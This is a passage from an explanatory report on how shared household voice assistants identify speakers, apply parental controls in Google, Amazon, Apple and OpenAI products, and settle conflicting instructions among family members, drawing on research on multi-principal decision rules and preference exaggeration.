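For lights, *B* and *C* might both be 1, because failing to turn on a lamp for Ana is about as bad as turning it on for the wrong person. The assistant should then act when *p* is above 0.5. For a purchase, *B* might be 1 and *C* 50, which gives a threshold of 50/51, or about 0.98. These values are only illustrative. If Ana can cancel an order easily and *C* falls to 5, the threshold falls to about 0.83, so making mistakes easy to undo can help as much as using a better microphone.

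The formula requires a probability, and a similarity score is not one. Suppose the system has a 5% rate for both kinds of error, and that it has just accepted a voice as Ana's. If she makes half of the attempts to buy things in her name, the probability that it is really her is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

That is enough for the lights but not for the purchase. If Leo has been trying to buy game credits and makes nine of every ten purchase attempts, the probability that Ana is speaking falls to 0.68. If Ana makes nine of every ten, it rises to 0.994. A match to an adult's voice is therefore weaker evidence for requests that children often make than for those that only adults care about.

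Developers often need one fixed threshold for many requests, and can choose it by estimating the average cost of errors. Shangguan and colleagues use a standard formula:

*D*(*θ*) = *C*ₘᵢₛₛ*P*ₜₐᵣ*P*ₘᵢₛₛ(*θ*) + *C*fa(1 − *P*ₜₐᵣ)*P*fa(*θ*)

*P*ₜₐᵣ is the share of attempts that are genuine, *P*ₘᵢₛₛ and *P*fa are the false-reject and false-accept rates at threshold *θ*, and the two *C* terms are the costs of each error. The benchmark weights both errors equally, which may be reasonable for choosing a playlist. For payments, *C*fa should be far higher, so the system that does best on the benchmark might not be the best one to use.

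The assistant can also ask for confirmation. Suppose the time and annoyance of asking amount to *k*, that Ana always confirms her own requests and that nobody else can. Asking is then worth *pB* − *k*. It beats doing nothing when *p* > *k*/*B*, while acting at once beats asking when *p* > 1 − *k*/*C*. With *k* = 0.5, the assistant should refuse a purchase when *p* is below 0.5, ask when it is between 0.5 and 0.99, and order immediately above that. For lights, with the same *k*, asking is never the best choice.

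### Responses to doubt

The calculation does not determine what form the confirmation should take. The comparison below is based mostly on reasoning about how each response would work in Ana's kitchen, not on trials in homes.

| Response | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe default | Plays family-friendly music | Requests with a harmless version | An adult may get less than they asked for |
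| Question | "Whose calendar would you like?" | Honest confusion | Anyone can give a false answer |
| Confirmation on a phone | Ana approves the order on her own phone | Purchases and door locks | She may be busy, or Leo may be using her phone |
| PIN | Ana types a code on the display | An adult who has no phone nearby | Others can watch or overhear it, and people forget codes |
| Refusal | The assistant declines and names an adult who can help | Serious harm with no way to confirm | The right person may be unable to act |

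Besides asking who is speaking, the assistant can ask a question that needs a longer answer, such as "What would you like to order, and when do you need it?" The extra speech gives the recogniser better evidence. This takes little effort, but it will not help much in telling apart sisters with similar voices.

Confirmation on a phone is stronger because it adds a different kind of evidence. If Leo passes as Ana 5% of the time and has her unlocked phone 2% of the time, and the two are independent, both happen 0.1% of the time. They are not independent if he waits to speak until he is playing a game on her phone. Asking for her fingerprint or face on the phone would make this harder. The request would also show her exactly what she was approving, which fits the 2018 survey, in which most people wanted a homeowner to agree explicitly to other people's purchases.

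A PIN works when the phone is upstairs, but Ana should type it, because everyone in the room would hear it if she said it aloud. Singh and colleagues note that passwords are difficult for young children who cannot yet write or type. That doesn't matter when a PIN protects adult purchases, but it makes a PIN a poor way for Leo to reach his own stories and music.

When an assistant refuses a request, it should say whether it is unsure who is speaking or the speaker lacks permission. If Ben hears "I couldn't recognise your voice", he has no reason to blame Ana and knows that he can try his phone instead. The assistant should also keep private information out of its questions. "Is this Mia, asking about her appointment on Tuesday?" would reveal the appointment to whoever was speaking.

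### Who bears the cost of caution

An assistant that treats speakers as children whenever it is unsure will treat some adults as children. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the component that told adults from children recognised 99.6% of children's clips and 95% of adults', so it mistook about one adult clip in twenty for a child's. If the rate were the same at home, an adult who makes 20 requests a day would be mistaken for a child about once a day. An earlier version, trained on equal numbers of adult and child clips, recognised only 42.1% of the adults. A manufacturer could therefore report an excellent result on children even if its system misidentified most adults.

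Mistaking the grandmother for a child may be trivial if she asks for a song. But if she asks whether she can take a painkiller with her tablets and the assistant tells her to speak to a grown-up, it has insulted her and failed to help. Once the assistant has good evidence that someone is an adult, such as a match with an enrolled profile or Ana's confirmation, that evidence should override any guess about age for the rest of the visit. Guest settings could make this easier.

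Some people also face far more errors than others. Shangguan and colleagues found an average error rate of 24.8% in tests involving accents and dialects, and even the best systems had error rates of 20% to 22%. For example, an assistant might reject Ben 5% of the time and a relative with an unfamiliar accent 30% of the time. If it allowed three attempts per request, it would lock Ben out about once in 8,000 requests and the relative about once in 37, assuming the attempts are independent.

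The assistant should offer people it often rejects a fuller enrolment, and then a phone or PIN that does not depend on their voice, rather than lower the threshold for everyone, which would let in more impostors. It should offer the phone or PIN after the first rejection, so that they don't have to repeat themselves in front of the family. For low-risk actions such as turning on a light, it can skip recognition.

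### A camera or a phone as a further clue

A smart display with a camera could see who is standing in front of it. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 AI models used this kind of information. In one type of task, a person asked for something in "my room", and the model had to recognise the speaker by face or voice and look up which room was theirs. The best model chose the right device 72.4% of the time, compared with 91.7% for humans. Adding tools for recognising faces and speakers, with guidance on when to use them, raised a different model's score from 69.5% to 78.1%.

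Models often chose a device in the room where the person was, without looking up any information about the household's members, so many of the failures had nothing to do with vision. Most of the scenes were computer-generated, with artificial voices, and the researchers did not test how much the camera helped compared with voice alone. The results therefore don't show that a camera would make Ana's purchases much safer.

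The loss of privacy is clearer. To recognise Ana when she orders cat food, a camera has to be ready to watch everyone who enters the kitchen, including the babysitter and Leo's friends. The assistant needs stored images of family members' faces, in addition to voice profiles that some laws already treat as sensitive. Processing the images on the device and deleting them at once would reduce the risk, but visitors can't easily check that this happens.

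Detecting a nearby phone reveals less about what people are doing, but it is weaker evidence of who is speaking. If Ana's phone is charging on the worktop while she is in the garden, the assistant will be more likely to mistake Leo's voice for hers. Continuous detection also creates a record of when each person is at home, which a controlling partner could misuse. Leo and the grandmother may not have phones to detect.

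Asking Ana to approve a purchase on her phone avoids most of these problems, because the system needs her attention only when there is something to approve and does not need to track the phone between purchases. A camera may still be worthwhile for someone who cannot speak clearly or use a phone, if that person wants it and the others in the home know when it is on.

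## What can a household set on the products now on sale?

After an assistant matches a voice to a profile, the manufacturer's settings determine what the match changes. In products on sale in late 2026, it matters most for children, whose parents can filter answers, block purchases and limit how long they use the assistant. Ana and Ben have far fewer settings for the babysitter, a visiting child or each other.

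### Roles in a Google home

Gemini for Home is replacing Google Assistant on Google's speakers and displays. The older assistant will stop working on them on 2 August 2027, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*. Until then, a household can choose whether to switch, but the choice applies to everyone. Once a home opts in, all its members can use the new features on every eligible device, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, and Google doesn't let the home switch its voice assistant back. An update described in Thurrott's *Google Gemini for Home adds Spanish support and launches in Mexico* also made Gemini for Home available to children with supervised accounts.

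Google gives each person in a home one of two roles. An Admin can add and remove people and devices, change any setting and delete the home's history. A Member gets basic device controls, and an Admin can grant two more permissions. "Activity" lets a Member see the history of cameras, locks and people's presence at home, which Google can keep for up to 60 days. "Settings" gives a Member full control of automations and of every device, including those the household adds later.

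A child under 13, or under the local age of digital consent, joins as a Member with both permissions off. Only a parent in Family Link, Google's system for supervising children's accounts, can send the invitation. The child can't change the parental controls or filters. To enrol the child's voice, the parent hands over a phone and the child reads a few phrases aloud. If the child needs help reading, Google suggests that the parent whisper the phrases away from the microphone, so the device doesn't learn the parent's voice instead.

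Two roles and two switches give Ana only coarse control. Google Nest Community, the company's forum, promotes the child's role as a way for children to control lights and music and unlock the door after school. Ana may want Leo to control the lights but not the lock, and neither switch lets her allow one without the other. The babysitter needs an invitation by email, and Ana has to remember to remove her if her access should end with the shift. Mia is over 13, so the automatic limits that apply to Leo don't apply to her, and Ana has to choose her role without them.

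Google also advises homes with more than six members to first enrol the voices of people who need specific controls, such as children or guests. Ana's family, the grandmother and the babysitter total six, so this advice doesn't apply to them.

### Gemini for Home's three filter settings

A separate setting controls who hears unfiltered answers about sensitive topics, such as violent or explicit content. Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* lists three options. The table applies them to Leo, to a friend of his whose voice the device does not recognise, and to the grandmother before and after she enrols.

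| Speaker | Allow all responses | Filter responses for guests | Filter responses for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, 8, enrolled | Filtered | Filtered | Filtered |
| Leo's friend, 8, not enrolled | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered |
| Grandmother, not enrolled | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered |
| Grandmother, enrolled | Unfiltered | Unfiltered | Filtered |

Google treats the friend and the unenrolled grandmother the same under every option, because it counts anyone without a voice profile as a guest, whatever their age. Under "Allow all responses", the friend can get an answer that the device would withhold if Leo asked, and Leo, who is standing beside him, will hear it too. The setting's name is slightly misleading, since enrolled under-18s still get filtered answers.

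"Filter responses for guests" is the default, and it suits this household best. Ana can enrol the grandmother, who then gets ordinary answers for the rest of her visit. The friend's answers stay filtered without anyone having to enrol him. The drawback is that the setting also filters answers for adults who live there but haven't enrolled. Ben would get answers meant for a child until he set up his voice, which takes a few minutes.

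The default also works better when the device fails to recognise someone. Suppose this happens with one in ten of Leo's requests. "Allow all responses" would leave the answers to those requests unfiltered, while the default would treat him as a guest and filter them. But if the device mistakes Mia for Ana, the default gives Mia unfiltered answers, and only "Filter responses for everyone" prevents this.

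Removing a child's voice profile matters for the same reason. In instructions written mainly for the older Assistant, Google warns that a child whose profile is removed may be able to reach restricted content, and says that children can unlink their own voices. If Mia unlinked hers, she would get unfiltered answers under "Allow all responses", but not under the default setting.

None of the three options distinguishes Mia from Leo. An enrolled 15-year-old gets filtered answers just as an eight-year-old does, and Google describes the filtered answers only as "helpful but cautious". It is unclear whether that caution extends to Mia's question about contraception.

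The filter also depends on who asks, not on who is listening. When Ana asks at breakfast about a murder trial, she gets the adult answer and Leo hears it. A family that worries about this has to filter the answers everyone gets or ask such questions elsewhere.

### Google's other limits

A child can get more than answers from a display. Google's *Set up Digital Wellbeing* describes limits on screen time, scheduled quiet periods and a way to pause devices. Other filters block music with explicit lyrics and restrict video services. According to Google, these filters can cover everyone, or only guests and children with supervised accounts, so they can also apply to Leo's friend. All these controls work properly only if the household keeps its apps and devices up to date and each child is a member of the home.

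Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* describes purchases with Google Pay through the Gemini website, and Google does not list ordering goods among the speaker's functions. A wrong charge is therefore more likely to come from a browser that Ana left signed in than from a voice command in the kitchen.

The Gemini app on a phone or tablet also has different rules from the speaker. A parent has to turn the app on for a child under 13, and Google does not offer it to supervised accounts in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. On the speaker, upgrading the home gives an enrolled child access to Gemini, which parents who have decided against the app could easily miss.

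### Alexa+ and the child profile

Amazon builds its controls around a profile for each child. Amazon's *Add or Remove a Child Profile* says an adult creates one by entering the child's name and birthdate. The adult can then add a voice profile by following the steps in *Create an Alexa Voice ID for Your Child*. Adults also have profiles, and *What Are Alexa Profiles?* says some Echo displays can recognise people by sight.

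Alexa should switch to a children's mode when it recognises Leo, and switch back when Ana speaks. Amazon's 2024 statement *Discover entertainment and education parents can trust with Alexa* says this mode filters explicit lyrics and disables voice shopping. Leo therefore could not buy a video game, even though the general restriction on who may order by voice does not cover digital purchases. The statement predates Alexa+, so Ana should test the block before relying on it. The block also takes no account of Leo's claim that his mother agreed. Amazon says the purchase is refused, but doesn't describe any request that Ana could approve from work.

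In children's mode, Leo can play games and get "kid-friendly" answers. Amazon also lets children call approved contacts and use Drop In, an intercom between the household's devices. Leo may also be able to make emergency calls if the family has enabled them. This is a sensible exception, and Ana should check in advance whether it works on her device.

For longer conversations, Amazon offers a feature for children that answers questions on almost any topic and suggests new ones. According to *About the New Explore with Alexa*, it requires either a child profile with a voice profile or a device set to Kids Mode. Kids Mode suits Leo's bedroom, because a device that stays in that mode does not have to recognise anybody and treats his friend the same as Leo. In the kitchen, leaving it on would make every adult use a children's product, but automatic switching does not work for a friend with no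 profile. Ana can instead turn on Kids Mode when the friend arrives, which is Amazon's nearest equivalent to Google's guest filter.

Amazon says parents can use its Parent Dashboard, a website and app, to set time limits and age filters and to manage web access. They can also use it to see and manage a child's calls, messages, smart home controls and skills (voice apps that add functions to Alexa). Parents can read or hear the history of what a child asked in the Alexa app or its privacy settings, and that history includes the long exploratory conversations. Google explains how users can find their own commands and questions in Home History, but is less explicit about parents reading a child's.

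New hardware is adding capabilities faster than these profiles add separate settings for them. In October, Amazon (2026) announced an Echo speaker with a camera that can recognise a cereal box to help reorder it. The camera also lets a user who is elsewhere see the room through the Alexa app. When Ana uses it to check on Leo, she can also watch the babysitter.

### Apple's home devices

Apple ties a person's powers more closely to their own phone. In 2025, its HomePod speaker could recognise up to six people, each of whom needed an Apple account and an iPhone or iPad. When it recognised someone, it gave them access to their own music and, if they allowed it, their own messages and reminders. Other people could still ask for music or general information, so the grandmother could get a song without enrolling but could not set a reminder on her own list.

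Apple handled one of Ana's problems better than Amazon or Google. Since 2024, its Home app had let the person running a home give a guest access to chosen locks, garage doors and alarms on a schedule. Ana could let the babysitter unlock the door only on Friday evenings.

Children's purchases went through Ask to Buy on the child's own device. If Leo tried to buy the next level of his game on his iPad, Ana or another adult the family had named as a parent got a request on their own device and could accept or decline it. This is close to what most people in the 2018 access survey wanted, and it means the speaker does not have to determine whether "Mum said I can" is true. Apple did not give parents a transcript of what a child asked the HomePod.

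| | Alexa+ | Gemini for Home | HomePod (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enrol | Adults, and children for whom an adult makes a profile | Members of the home, including under-13s whom a parent adds | Up to six people with their own Apple account and device |
| Who changes the settings | The account holder, and parents through the Parent Dashboard | Admins, and partly Members with the Settings permission | The person who set up the home, and others they allow to edit it |
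| What a recognised child gets | Children's answers, games and approved contacts | Filtered answers, within any parental controls | Their own music and, if enabled, messages and reminders |
| What an unrecognised speaker gets | The device's ordinary settings | Filtered answers by default | Music and general answers |
| Purchases | Blocked for a recognised child, otherwise on by default | Not a listed function of the speaker | A parent approves requests from the child's own device |
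| What a parent can see later | The child's requests and contacts | Home History, and device history with permission | No transcript |

### ChatGPT's linked accounts and group chats

Chatbots avoid the recognition problem by making each person sign in. In September 2025, OpenAI let parents link their ChatGPT accounts to those of teenagers aged 13 or over. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept. Mia would then automatically get stricter content limits, which only Ana could relax. Ana could also set quiet hours and turn off voice mode, image generation or memory. She could not read Mia's conversations, though OpenAI promised to notify parents if its systems and reviewers found signs of serious danger. Mia could end the link, but Ana would find out.

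These controls give a teenager more say than either smart speaker does. Mia has to consent to supervision, and both sides can see when it ends. But the controls don't cover Leo, who is too young for an account, or a microphone that the whole family shares.

ChatGPT's group chats, which OpenAI released in November 2025, come closer to a shared assistant. Up to 20 people can talk to ChatGPT in one conversation, and each message carries the name of the account that sent it. OpenAI kept personal memories out of these chats, so ChatGPT would not bring up in front of Ana something Mia had told it privately. If anyone under 18 was present, ChatGPT limited sensitive content for the whole group. Google's default is the opposite, and an enrolled adult gets an unfiltered answer no matter who else is in the room. OpenAI's rule would be harder to apply on a smart speaker, which cannot detect a child who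 is listening quietly.

OpenAI may soon face that difficulty too. It has talked publicly about moving into hardware, but the details of its planned speaker come from the press. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) summarises a July Bloomberg report based on unnamed people familiar with the project. They described a portable speaker with no screen that would learn about its owner from a camera, other sensors and personal information such as emails. OpenAI reportedly planned to unveil it in 2026 and release it in 2027, although a lawsuit from Apple could delay it. At that point, OpenAI had not announced the device or any family settings for it. The report's reference to a single owner is worrying if it is accurate, because a kitchen speaker with access to Ana's emails needs a rule about what it may tell Leo.

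### Whether the controls work

Independent evidence is limited. There appears to be no published test that enrols a group of children on Alexa+ or Gemini for Home and counts how often each product applies the right restrictions. ConnectSafely, an online safety organisation, tried a children's Echo Dot supplied by Amazon for its review, *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*. It found that the device is almost identical to the ordinary model and that its child settings are on by default but can be switched off. This is useful to a buyer, but the review did not measure how reliably the settings work.

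Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post reported in October 2025 that, in an informal test, he had got round ChatGPT's controls in minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. Unenrolling a voice exploits a similar weakness, because in both cases the restrictions are tied to an identity and a child can escape them by not being recognised.

Google says its answer filters "aren't perfect", and tells parents to supervise their children and check Gemini's answers. A proper test would have to separate cases where the device recognises Leo but still gives him an unsuitable answer from cases where it fails to recognise him at all. It should also count how often adults get answers meant for a child. Families can do a rough version themselves. Ana could ask Leo to call from across the room for a song with explicit lyrics, then to try to buy something she can cancel. They could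 repeat both checks after his voice has changed.

### Which kinds of supervision the settings support

Nearly all of these settings are for restrictive mediation. Households can also use Amazon's history for monitoring and the camera on the new Echo for a form of remote supervision.

The products support active mediation mostly through advice to parents. Google asks parents to remind children that Gemini is not a person or a friend, and suggests exploring the Gemini app together. The settings described here don't let Ana attach her reason to a limit so that Leo hears it when the device refuses, and they don't include a joint mode in which the assistant waits for Ben to answer first. For co-use, Ana and Mia could share a ChatGPT group chat, but they would have to type or use their own devices.

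Amazon's "Magic Word", an older feature for children, praised them for saying "please", which Amazon described as positive reinforcement. This supports a rule that many parents have, but the praise comes from the smart speaker rather than the parent.

### Two parents, one home

The products offer little for two adults who share authority. In a Google home, Ana can make Ben an Admin, a role Google recommends for trusted partners. Each can then use all the Admin powers without the other's agreement. Google lists removing "other people, including you" among those powers, so either can remove the other from the home. Either can also loosen a filter the other has tightened or delete the home's history.

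If Ana wants Ben to have less power over one matter, she has to make him a Member, which also takes away his right to add devices and people. She can't, for example, control spending herself and leave television to him. Apple's purchase approvals are similar to Google's Admin role in that one parent's consent is enough. None of these settings requires both parents to agree before a major change or an expensive order.

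For most couples, letting each partner change any setting alone is probably better than requiring both to approve every change, such as a new bedtime. This works less well when they disagree. If Ana sets the display to filter content for everyone on Monday and Ben changes it back on Tuesday, Ben's setting applies.

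## What should the assistant do when two people give conflicting instructions?

If Ben's change to a filter replaces Ana's, the household already has a precedence rule, which is to follow the latest instruction. Other rules are possible, and each suits some conflicts better than others. One example is enough to compare them. Ben has told the assistant "no screens after eight", and at ten past eight Ana tells it to put on a film for Mia.

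### Kinds of conflict

| Conflict | Example | What the assistant needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Child against parent | Ana says no film tonight, and Leo asks for one. | Whether the matter is one for a parent to decide |
| Parent against parent | Ana asks the assistant to book a holiday, and Ben tells it to wait. | Whether each knows what the other wants, and how easily they could undo the action |
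| Standing rule against fresh request | Ana has banned music at dinner, then asks for some on Leo's birthday. | Whether she wants an exception or a new rule |
| Two people wanting one device | Mia asks for music on the speaker while Leo is listening to a story. | Whether another device would do |
| Absent adult against one in the room | Ana, who is at work, has ruled out videos before homework. The babysitter asks for a cartoon. | Which decisions Ana has left to the babysitter |

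In the case of Mia's film, the parents' instructions conflict, and one is a new request while the other is a standing rule. If Ben is out, the conflict is also between an absent adult and one in the room.

Some apparent conflicts come from missing information. *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that one person has told to leave the kitchen counter alone because the sealant is fresh. Another person, who doesn't know this, tells the robot to put the groceries there. The second person would probably choose another place if they knew about the sealant, so the robot should tell them before it considers whose instruction prevails. Similarly, Ana may not know that Ben has made a rule.

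Other conflicts disappear because one action satisfies both people. If Ana wants the room at 18 to 21 degrees and Ben wants it at 20 to 23, 20 or 21 suits both. *KRATOS* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2019) calls this a soft conflict, and uses "hard conflict" for cases where the two ranges don't overlap.

Requests for different devices can also clash, because people in one room share its light, noise and temperature. In *Routine Creation in Multi-User Contexts*, Barricelli and Fogli (2023) describe one person who wants the light on to read and another who wants it off to sleep. They also point out that an assistant often can't tell how long an activity will last. If one routine starts music at 7:00 and another turns on the television in the same room at 7:10, they clash only if somebody is still listening to the music.

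### Seven rules and one film

| Rule | What happens at ten past eight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Latest wins | The film plays. | Leo could cancel a parent's ban by speaking after it. |
| Strictest wins | The film does not play. | Either parent can block the other, even after the reason for a ban has gone. |
| Rank | There is no answer, because Ana and Ben are equals. | A parent's passing whim beats a child's important need. |
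| Owner of the matter | There is no answer unless the parents have put one of them in charge of Mia's evenings. | Somebody has to assign each matter in advance. |
| Weighted preferences | The film plays if Ana and Ben feel equally strongly and Mia's wish counts at all. | People gain by exaggerating, and several children can outvote a parent. |
| Turn-taking | The film plays if Ben got his way last time. | Mia's bedtime depends on whose turn it is. |
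| Asking | The assistant tells Ana about Ben's rule and asks what she wants. | Frequent questions are tiresome, and the right person may be away. |

The owner of a matter is whoever has the best claim to authority over it. For example, Mia owns her alarm clock, while Ana and Ben jointly own her bedtime.

The "latest wins" rule, under which the assistant follows the most recent instruction, works well when both instructions come from the same person. If Ana asks for jazz and then for the news, she has changed her mind. The rule only causes trouble when Ana contradicts an instruction from Ben and the assistant acts as though she were withdrawing her own. An assistant with one memory for the whole household can easily make this mistake if it saves "no screens after eight" without recording who said it.

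### Adding up preferences or putting people in order

In the formula from Yang and colleagues, the assistant multiplies each action's value to each person by that person's weight, then adds the results. Suppose Ana has a weight of 0.6, and Mia and Leo have 0.2 each. Ana has banned films tonight, but she doesn't feel strongly about it, so a film is worth −0.2 to her. It is worth +1 to each child, and no film is worth 0 to everybody. The film then scores

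0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

This is more than 0, so the assistant plays the film, although Ana has banned it and has three times the weight of either child. If the children shared the remaining weight equally, Ana would need more than 83% of the total to get her way. A visiting friend who also wanted the film would make that even harder.

Under *strict precedence*, the assistant first rules out any action that breaks an instruction from someone with higher authority in the matter. It then compares preferences only among the remaining actions. The film is therefore ruled out, however much the children want it. Yang and colleagues used strict precedence in their test of conflicting instructions, but gave people equal weights when the task was to schedule a meeting.

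A weighted sum can also let a child decide when the parents disagree. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a weight of 0.4 and the children 0.1 each. The film is worth +1 to Ana, −1 to Ben, +1 to Mia and nothing to Leo, who is asleep. Its score is 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.1, so the assistant plays it. The parents' preferences cancel out, which leaves Mia's to decide her own bedtime.

Strict precedence ignores how much a decision matters to the person who loses. Barricelli and Fogli describe a young person who needs the lights on to study for an exam and an adult who wants them lower to watch television. In a considerate household the adult would give way, but under a rule based only on rank, the adult would always win. Barricelli and Fogli borrow the computing term "starvation" for what happens to low-ranking users whose requests the system keeps denying.

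Much of this problem goes away if the assistant distinguishes limits from preferences. "No films tonight" is a limit, and the children's enthusiasm should not outweigh it. "I'd rather have the radio on" is a preference, which Ana might give up if she knew Mia needed the speaker for a French listening exercise. The assistant can apply strict precedence to limits, but with preferences it can weigh one against another or suggest taking turns. When Ana's wording doesn't show which she means, the assistant has to ask her.

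### Why people overstate their wishes

Ana could have won the vote on the film by exaggerating. If she had claimed the film was worth −0.7 to her, its score would have been −0.02. Economists have studied this problem in voting and auctions for decades, and researchers at Berkeley have studied it in machines that serve several people.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the *assistance game*, a mathematical model in which a robot tries to help a person but has to learn what they want from their behaviour. With one person, the robot and the person both do best if the person makes their wishes clear. The paper considers several people with different wishes. The robot tries to maximise the total benefit, but each person cares only about their own share, so some of them gain by misleading it.

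A thermostat shows how. Suppose Ana wants 18 degrees, Mia wants 21, and the assistant sets the average of what they ask for. If both are honest, they get 19.5. If Mia asks for 24, they get 21, exactly what she wanted. A second paper, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), gives a general recipe for systems that match the average of several people's behaviour. With *n* people, the ideal exaggeration is

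*n* × what you want − the total of what the others ask for,

which for Mia is 2 × 21 − 18 = 24. If Ana notices and does the same sum, she will ask for 12, and Mia will then ask for 30.

The researchers also tested this on a small grid, where a robot inferred what two simulated people valued from the routes they took. One of them did best by taking an honest route when their wishes partly overlapped, but did better with a route they would not have chosen alone when their wishes had nothing in common. In the second paper, a computer found the best misleading route very quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent people from misleading the robot. Even a child can learn, without calculating anything, that "I'm freezing!" works better than "I'm a bit cold".

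A theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 limits how well any precedence rule can discourage people from misrepresenting what they want. If people care little about their own demonstrations compared with what the robot does afterwards, only two kinds of rule ensure that nobody gains by misrepresenting their preferences. One lets a single person decide, and the other allows only two possible outcomes. Rules that use chance are also limited, because they have to be random mixtures of much the same two kinds.

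This favours strict precedence. If Ana alone decides whether there is a film, Leo gains nothing by telling the assistant how desperately he wants one. The exception for two outcomes is also useful. If the assistant offers the children two films and counts their votes, each child does best by voting honestly, although whoever picks the two films has much of the power.

The remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose is to make exaggeration costly. In what they call a *collegial* arrangement, people get a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions, and the robot learns from those actions. Each person then tries to maximise

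*β* × reward from their own action + expected reward from the robot's action,

where *β* measures how much their own action matters to them compared with the robot's. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than *M*, honesty is everyone's best policy once *β* is greater than *M*. If rewards can be fractions, *β* has to exceed *M* divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lesser one. So the requirement becomes very demanding when somebody is almost indifferent between two options. A smaller *β* still helps. In a vote with three people and three options, tactical voting could pay for a third of possible preferences when *β* was 0, and for a ninth when it was 1.

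For spoken requests, *β* is close to 0, because Mia loses nothing by saying "24 degrees". She would have a reason to be honest if each family member set the thermostat for an evening and lived with the result, and the assistant learned from their choices. The first paper shows how long this might take. In its version, people take turns controlling the system, which then makes one decision by majority. Each person does best by being honest if everyone has more than 2*C*/*ε* turns, where *C* is an upper limit on anyone's reward and *ε* is the gap between a person's best option and the next. If *C* is 1 and *ε* is 0.1, each person needs more than 20 turns. Ana's family of four would spend over 80 evenings taking turns before the assistant made one decision about the temperature.

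No family would do that, but the principle supports ordinary turn-taking. If Leo picks Friday's film and has to watch it himself, he has a good reason to pick one he likes. Turn-taking could be refined using another result from the first paper, because people's favourites alone may not reveal the best compromise. Mia may want a horror film and Leo a cartoon, while both would enjoy a nature documentary almost as much. Fickinger and colleagues therefore have the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before, which brings out second and third choices. On a family film night, this means that each person can't pick the same film twice.

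Repetition can also distort what an assistant learns. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters got it to make racist comments, partly by sending so many extreme messages. An assistant that learned a household's taste in music by counting requests would give too much weight to a boy who asks for the same song forty times a day. Yang and colleagues warn that without an explicit rule for settling conflicts, language models may favour whoever is more assertive or speaks more often.

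### Systems that settle conflicts for the household

Engineers have built several systems that apply rules like these. KRATOS, by Sikder and colleagues, runs on Samsung's SmartThings platform and combines rank with negotiation. The owners of the home, here the parents, have priority 0, other adults 1, guests 2 and children 3. Nobody can give a new user a higher rank than their own. The table shows how KRATOS handles conflicts over a thermostat, with temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit.

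| Ranks | Ranges requested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 60–70 and 75–80 | 60–70, the higher-ranked person's range. KRATOS tells both people. |
| Different | 60–70 and 65–75 | 60–70, unless the higher-ranked person accepts the overlap, 65–70. |
| Equal | 60–70 and 75–80 | 67–75, roughly the average, if both people accept it. |
| Equal | 60–70 and 65–75 | 65–70, the overlap. KRATOS tells both people. |

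A person could shift the result in the third row by exaggerating. If the person who wants 75 to 80 asked for 80 to 90, the average would rise to 70 to 80. The other person can refuse that result, though, which limits what anyone gains by exaggerating.

Sikder and colleagues asked 43 smart home users, in 14 groups, to choose roles and write rules for shared devices. KRATOS resolved every conflict that resulted, usually in about a second or less. The paper gives the number of rules as 309 in some places and 219 in others, but reports a 100% success rate throughout. That rate shows that KRATOS did what its designers intended, but not that the people involved thought the results were fair. The researchers left a study of usability for later.

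KRATOS would not settle Ana and Ben's disagreement. It can't average a film and no film, and if two equals reject a compromise, it refers the matter to someone of higher rank, but nobody in the house ranks above Ana and Ben. Because KRATOS uses a single ranking, the babysitter, as a guest, also outranks Mia in everything, including the time of Mia's alarm.

Barricelli and Fogli's add-on for Alexa checks for conflicts when someone creates a scheduled routine. Each user has ranked nine motives, such as study, health, rest and entertainment. If the new routine clashes with an existing one, the routine whose motive ranks higher on its creator's own list prevails. If the motives rank equally, the add-on compares the users' ranks, which depend on age, and if those are also equal, the older routine stays. When a conflict is only possible, because the length of an activity is unknown, the add-on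 notifies the user and lets them decide.

Checking for conflicts in advance is a good idea because the person is already thinking about the routine and can easily change it. Comparing motives would let Mia's exam revision take priority over Ana's television, as it should. But the method relies on people to state their motives honestly, and it compares positions in largely unrelated lists. If Mia ranks entertainment first and Ana ranks rest third, Mia's nine o'clock music routine would override Ana's quiet one, and the add-on would delete Ana's routine and notify her. A family of three and four housemates tried the add-on, completed their tasks and liked the approach, but they were too few to show how it would work in a real quarrel.

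Lee and colleagues used language models in MAP to plan a week for three people with competing wishes. Each test scenario had its own precedence rule. At a consulting firm, client meetings came before team meetings. In a house with a shared thermostat, the housemates talked it over. In a care home, a robot prioritized residents in alphabetical order.

Alphabetical order is easy to check and nobody can manipulate it, but it ignores need and favours the same people every time. In Ana's household, the order would be Ana, Ben, Leo and Mia, so the film would play because Ana's name comes first. A rota would be just as predictable and would let everyone go first sometimes.

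MAP is better evidence of how an assistant can lose track of a rule than of which rule it should follow. Each scenario had 60 preferences and schedule entries, which produced 12 conflicts. A single GPT-4 model, since replaced by much better ones, took account of only about half of the entries, and in the worst scenario resolved about 30% of the conflicts. MAP did much better by using separate models to find the relevant entries and another to plan. If the kitchen assistant doesn't retrieve Ben's rule when Ana speaks, it will play the film without noticing a conflict, however good its precedence rule is. Newer models still make mistakes with instructions from several users.

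Twelve adults also tried MAP with imaginary people's schedules, and the researchers concluded that users should help check its resolutions. None of the three studies followed a family that had to live with the study's rule.

### What AI developers' written rules cover

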